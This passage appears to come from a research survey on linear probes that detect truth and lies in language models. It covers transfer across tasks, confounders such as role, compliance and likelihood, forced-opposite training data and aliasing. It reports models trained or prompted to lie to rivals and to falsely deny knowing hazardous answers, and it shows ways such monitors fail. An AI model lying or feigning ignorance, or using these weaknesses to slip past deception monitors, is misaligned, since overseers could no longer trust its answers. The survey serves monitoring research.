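A short instruction can also change how well a probe transfers. When the researchers put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, probes trained on arithmetic transferred almost perfectly to plain, negated and joined city statements. Without the instruction, transfer was limited. But probes trained without the instruction often failed on activations from prompts that included it, and transfer to the harder counting tasks was poor with or without it.

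Poulis and colleagues also ran two control prompts to check that the extra words alone did not cause these effects. Another possible explanation is that adding the question changes the kind of information the probe picks up. The last token then comes just before the model's answer, so a direction shared by sums and cities could represent an upcoming "yes" or "no".

### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ in more than the variety of their training data:

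| Study | What the main labels describe | Where the probe reads |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Answers and statements supplied to the model | Selected attention heads, last token |
| Azizian and colleagues | The model's own answers | Last layer or three-quarters of the way up, end of the answer |
| *Probing the Geometry of Truth* | Mostly statements and answers supplied to the model | One layer, less than halfway up, last token |
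| Ying and colleagues | Supplied claims and the model's own lies | One layer, less than halfway up, average over the reply |
| Poulis and colleagues | Statements supplied to the model | Every layer, last token |

(Attention heads are the parts of each layer that move information between tokens. Liu and colleagues found them at least 3 points more accurate than layer activations.)

The source of the answers is probably the most important difference. When a researcher supplies a false statement such as "The city of Lima is in Kenya", the model usually has information that contradicts it. Servedio and colleagues and Cheang and colleagues found that a model's own wrong answers are harder to detect. This may be because the model often has no better information. Azizian and colleagues' probes therefore had a harder task than probes trained and tested on simple statements.

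Their mixtures may also have been unbalanced. The paper doesn't report the share of correct answers for each task, and a model presumably answers simple arithmetic problems correctly more often than obscure factual questions. Their plots show activations clustering much more clearly by task than by correctness. A probe trained on six tasks could therefore have learned to tell those tasks apart, which would not help on the seventh. This could make mixtures look less helpful than they are, though it can't explain why probes trained on a single task transfer poorly.

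Thresholds also contributed. When Azizian and colleagues used conformal prediction to set thresholds that limit false acceptances, the share of incorrect answers accepted fell from 34% to 25%, while the share of correct answers accepted rose from 52% to 56%. On a single task, changing the threshold moves both shares in the same direction, so the original thresholds were probably too high for some tasks and too low for others. A stricter version reduced false acceptances to 9% but accepted only 24% of the correct answers.

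Much of the conflict disappears once topic and task are separated. Probes trained on several topics transfer well to new ones when the task stays the same, as in Bürger and colleagues' test. Probes also transfer among the three datasets of general factual questions in Azizian and colleagues' study. But a probe can fail when the task changes, even if the topic stays the same, as with the counting statements. Biology questions are an exception because they are also factual, yet probes do not transfer well between them and the general questions. The reason may be their subject or the form of their answers.

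None of this settles whether a single direction covers every task. A direct test would balance correct and incorrect answers within each task, try several layers, and hold out one whole task at a time. One could already run a version of this test on Ying and colleagues' data by training a probe on everything except sycophantic lies and then testing it on those lies.

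## Instructions and roles that stand in for truth

Probes trained on ordinary claims barely work on sycophantic lies, which differ from those claims mainly in the situation that produces them. The situation can also confound a training set. Suppose half the statements on every topic are true, but the model makes all the true ones as a helpful assistant and all the false ones while playing a conspiracy theorist. A probe that detected only the role would classify every statement correctly, so testing it on a new topic would not expose the problem.

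### The same questions in two roles

For *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski and colleagues built a dataset with this flaw and then a version without it. They used 15 characters who reject well-known facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from George Orwell's *1984*. A short system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) sets up each role, and each character answers 77 to 135 yes/no questions. The Ptolemaic astronomer, for example, must say whether the Earth travels around the Sun once each year.

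Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B answered every question twice, once in character and once as a helpful assistant. The researchers kept the 1,486 questions that all three models answered correctly as the assistant and incorrectly in character, which gave 8,916 responses (1,486 questions × 3 models × 2 roles).

Every question has one true and one false answer from each model, so even the narrowest topic is balanced. The words "yes" and "no" don't predict the label well either, since a rule that labeled every "no" answer true would be right 52% of the time. But the system prompt predicts the label every time. The true answer also had the higher log probability in 83% of pairs, on average across the characters.

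To remove the first cue, the researchers put both answers after the character's prompt, as if the model had given each in that role. Since both answers follow the same prompt, a probe has to tell the answers themselves apart. The other cue now points to the false answer, because the true one is out of character and therefore less probable.

These labels depend on what counts as a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as a helpful assistant. A model that plays a flat-earther and calls the Earth flat is lying by this definition. They include role-play because the user reads the same false claim whether or not the model is playing a part.

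A probe might instead follow the character's beliefs, and some evidence suggests that probes partly do. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* compares false claims that a historical character would have accepted with false claims on the same topics that the character would have rejected. For Darwin, one accepted claim is that an aether transmits light waves. When Llama 3.3 70B was prompted to play each character, the accepted falsehoods held up better on a truth probe than the rejected ones for all 15 characters, though they still didn't look true. In models fine-tuned to play the characters, accepted falsehoods averaged 0.43 on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one. Accepted claims that were true averaged 0.86.

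### Truth against likelihood, belief and compliance

Von Klinski and colleagues also made three smaller test sets, each of which sets truth against one suspected confounder:

- Likelihood (200 answers): the model sees many rounds of a quiz in which only wrong answers earn points, so a wrong answer to the last question is more probable than the right one.
- Persona belief (200 answers): the prompt introduces a character who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, and adds that the answer may agree or disagree with her.
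- Compliance (400 answers): the prompt demands a number in square brackets, but the right answer to 7 + 6 appears as "(13)" and a wrong one as "[11]". Other examples demand round brackets, so the type of bracket doesn't give away the label.

A probe that tracked only the confounder would have an AUROC of 0 on its test. The table shows results for eight kinds of earlier probe on Llama 3.3 70B. "Own prompts" means each answer follows the prompt that produced it, and "shared prompt" means both answers follow the character's prompt.

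| What the probe learned to separate | Own prompts | Shared prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Honest and untruthful instructions | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Honest and deceptive role-play | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
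| Honest and deceptive answers, after "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |

Six of the eight did reasonably well with the original prompts, but seven fell below chance on the compliance test. The exception, in the last row, ranked most of the characters' answers backwards.

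The first row matters most for topic-balanced data. The probe in that row was trained on Marks and Tegmark's statements about cities and about Spanish translations, with their negations, so its training set had two balanced topics and both polarities. It scored 0.899 on the characters' answers but only 0.105 on the compliance test.

One likely reason is that each training statement follows the request "Please state a fact." A false statement doesn't do what the user asked, so truth and compliance match in every example. This can't be the whole explanation, because a version of the probe trained on plain text, without any request, scored only 0.070. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that teaching chat models to be honest links dishonesty with breaking instructions in general. The probes may also have reacted to an improbable choice of bracket, although both versions did well on the likelihood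 test.

The probes in the second and third rows were trained on pairs in which the same true fact follows two opposite instructions. Every statement in their training data is true, so the label is unrelated to truth. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* trains its probes in a similar way and leaves out the last five tokens of each reply to hide whether the stated fact is true. Such a probe can learn to recognise a dishonest instruction, but that does not help when both answers follow the same prompt. With the shared prompt, the second-row probe's score fell from 0.862 to 0.438. The third-row probe did better on Llama, but on Gemma 3 27B its score fell from 0.982 to 0.201.

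Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) say in *Position* that deception probes may react to role-play, villainous characters or high-stakes vocabulary instead of deception.

Inserting an answer that the model did not give under that prompt could itself lower a probe's score. To check this, the researchers also placed both answers after the helpful assistant's prompt. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.991 there, compared with 0.328 after the character's prompt. Each test includes one answer that the model did not give under that prompt, so insertion alone can't explain the low score. Switching from the character's prompt to the assistant's also changes which answer follows the instructions and is more probable, from the false one to the true one.

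### Forced-opposite questions

As a remedy, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* adds element symbols to the same two topics and gives each topic three equally weighted formats. Two are affirmative and negated statements. In the third, which the paper calls forced-opposite questions, the system prompt instructs the model to give the wrong answer. For example, the model is told to answer "No" whatever the question, and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data include both "Yes", labeled true, and "No", labeled false. The models put more than 99% of the probability on the wrong answer they were told to give, so in this format the true answer is unlikely and violates the instruction.

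A logistic regression probe trained on this mixture scored 0.980 on the characters' answers with their own prompts, 0.976 with the shared prompt, and 1.000 on all three confounder tests. The perfect scores are weak evidence, because the researchers designed the training data to remove these confounders. The characters' answers are a better test, because the training data contain no characters and cover other subjects. But the shared prompt, like the training data, puts truth in conflict with compliance and likelihood.

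The new probe differs from the earlier statement probes in several ways, and an ablation, which changes one part at a time, separates their effects:

| Training data and token | Own prompts | Shared prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two topics, plain text, last token of the statement | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same, read at the end-of-turn token | 0.900 | 0.898 | 0.923 | 0.465 | 0.164 |
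| The same, in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Two topics with forced-opposite questions | 0.981 | 0.975 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Three topics with forced-opposite questions | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Most of the improvement on the characters' answers came from reading the activation at the token that ends the model's turn. Adding forced-opposite questions raised these scores further and fixed the probe's results on the compliance test. The third topic made no measurable difference, so this further gain came from the new format.

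In all three confounder tests, the true answer is the disobedient one, so a probe that had learned to label obedient answers as false could also pass. The assistant's prompt can be used to check for this, because the true answer there is the obedient one. The new probe scored 0.978 with that prompt and 0.976 with the character's, so compliance now seems to have little effect on it.

The mixture helps to prevent such an overcorrection. If a false reply to "Please state a fact" counts as disobedient, truth and compliance agree in two-thirds of the training examples and disagree in the remaining third. As in the earlier calculation for truth × topic, let the truth component have length *g* and the compliance component length *c*. On the compliance test, the gap between true and false scores for a difference-in-means probe is then proportional to

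*g*² − *c*² without the forced-opposite questions, and

*g*² − *c*²/3 with them.

With these questions, the probe ranks answers backwards only when *c* is more than about 1.7 times *g*, instead of whenever *c* is larger than *g*. Making half of the examples forced-opposite would remove the *c*² term. Logistic regression can do better than this calculation suggests, because a boundary that classifies every training example correctly must also be right about the true answers that disobey the instruction.

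The results on the two Gemma models are less consistent. The new probe's average never fell below 0.900, but with the shared prompt the probe scored only 0.693 on Gemma 3 27B's answers as a wizard from the Harry Potter books. Scores were lowest for fictional characters on all three models, perhaps because the training text describes their worlds at length and mixes fictional facts with real ones.

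On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.990 on every confounder test but only 0.171 with the shared prompt. The low score must come from a combination of the three tested confounders or from something else. The researchers expect that many more confounders exist.

### Two labels that always agree in training

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a simple game to explain why more training data of the same kind cannot solve this problem. The prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the bit to an ally and its opposite to a rival.

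If a researcher trains a probe only on ally trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer are the same in every example. A truth probe and a prescribed-answer probe therefore have identical activations and labels, and training produces the same weights. A perfect score on held-out ally trials is equally consistent with either kind of probe. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

The two descriptions make opposite predictions for rival trials, where the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the bit. Suppose two rival trials have bit 1 and two have bit 0, which gives four pairs with one trial of each kind. If the probe scores the bit-1 trial higher in one pair and lower in the other three, its AUROC as a truth probe is 0.25. Scoring the same probe against the prescribed answer swaps the labels, so those three pairs count as correct and the AUROC is 0.75. The two AUROCs for rival trials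 always add up to 1, even when some scores are tied.

An AUROC close to 0 for truth is thus the same result as an AUROC close to 1 for the prescribed answer. It does not show that the model has lost or hidden the truth.

Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B on the game until it always gave rivals a false answer. At the last layer, probes trained only on ally trials averaged an AUROC of 0.006 for truth on rival trials, over three training runs. Probes trained on both ally and rival trials scored 1.000 on the rival trials.

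The mixed probes also had about 700 training examples instead of about 350, and Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal numbers. The result shows that a linear probe can still recover the true bit, but it does not show how much of the improvement comes from separating the two labels. Because the prompt states the bit, the probe may be reading a copy that the model retained.

Aliasing can reverse a probe's ranking on rival trials, but it does not always do so. In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B followed written instructions to deceive rivals, without reward training. Two probes trained with different wordings of those instructions both classified held-out ally trials perfectly, but on rival trials one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986.

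The results also depend on the layer. In the models where the last-layer ranking reversed, the ally-trained probe was usually perfect at some earlier layer. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) found something similar in models fine-tuned to make mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes on the middle layers usually tracked the model's knowledge, regardless of its output.

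The game has the same structure as the table of signs for truth, polarity and topic. If an ally counts as + and a rival as −, the prescribed answer is truth × role. This product equals truth when the data include only ally trials, just as truth × topic equals truth when the data include only the first topic. In both cases, the fix is to add examples where the product differs from truth.

Each fix removes only the confounder it targets. If the model spoke only to allies, truth and truth × role would be identical however many balanced topics the dataset included. The ablation of the forced-opposite probe is consistent with this, since adding a third topic did not improve the result on the compliance test, but adding a new format corrected it.

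Examples that vary the role are also harder to get than examples on a second topic. Anyone can write true and false statements about chemical elements, but if nobody has caught a model lying, a researcher who wants to monitor it has no labeled lies to train on. Forced-opposite questions avoid this problem by inserting both answers, but they train the probe on text that the model would almost never produce under that prompt.

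For probes trained on honest and deceptive instructions, Jayabahu gives a check that needs no activations. Let *d*ₕ be the share of lies under the honest instruction and *d*_d the share under the deceptive one, counting only trials where the deceptive instruction asks for a lie. If both instructions are equally common, the labels "the instruction was deceptive" and "the model lied" agree in a share of trials equal to

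½ · [(1 − *d*ₕ) + *d*_d].

Llama-3.1-8B lied in 11.8% of trials under the honest instruction and 68.8% under the deceptive one, so the instruction matched the model's behavior about 78.5% of the time. If they matched every time, the data could not distinguish a probe that had learned to detect lying from one that had learned to detect the instruction.

### Truth and the model's own verdict

The first step in building a topic-balanced dataset is to choose facts that the model gets right. This creates another pair of labels that agree, because the true statements are also the ones the model would classify as true.

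Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, separated whether an answer is correct from whether the model judges it correct. Four models answered mathematical problems and questions about film actors several times each, then judged in a separate prompt whether a given answer was correct. Lu kept only confident judgements and examined the correct answers that the model rejected and the wrong answers that it accepted.

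A difference-in-means direction trained only on whether answers were correct still tracked the model's verdict. When Lu trained it on one subject and tested it on the other, it tended to rank endorsed wrong answers above rejected correct ones in all eight comparisons. These conflicts come from questions the model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, so they give little indication of how common the problem is in ordinary text. Tracking the model's verdict may be the right behaviour for a lie detector, since a lie is something the speaker believes to be false, but it is a serious fault in a probe meant to catch the model's honest mistakes.

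There was a similar ambiguity about whose opinion a probe tracks in earlier work on probes trained without labels. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), such probes appeared to track the opinion of a character in the prompt, but the paper notes that they might instead have detected whether two words in the prompt matched.

Controlling one of these features can bring subject matter back as a confounder. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz et al., 2026) studies a test set in which a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question. In Llama-3.3-70B's data, 125 of the 139 lies were such denials, and checking whether a reply denied knowledge gave an AUROC of 0.916. The paper therefore compares only replies that read "I do not know the answer.", 78 of them lies and 112 honest. On these, directions based on deceptive and honest role-play did no better on Llama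 than random directions can.

They then built another direction from questions that the model could answer and questions that nobody could, each followed by the same denial. It separated lies from honest denials on two of four models, and narrowly on a third. But the two sets of questions differed in topic and form, and a classifier given only their text distinguished them with 95% accuracy. With a second set of questions, written in matched pairs, its accuracy was still 86%.
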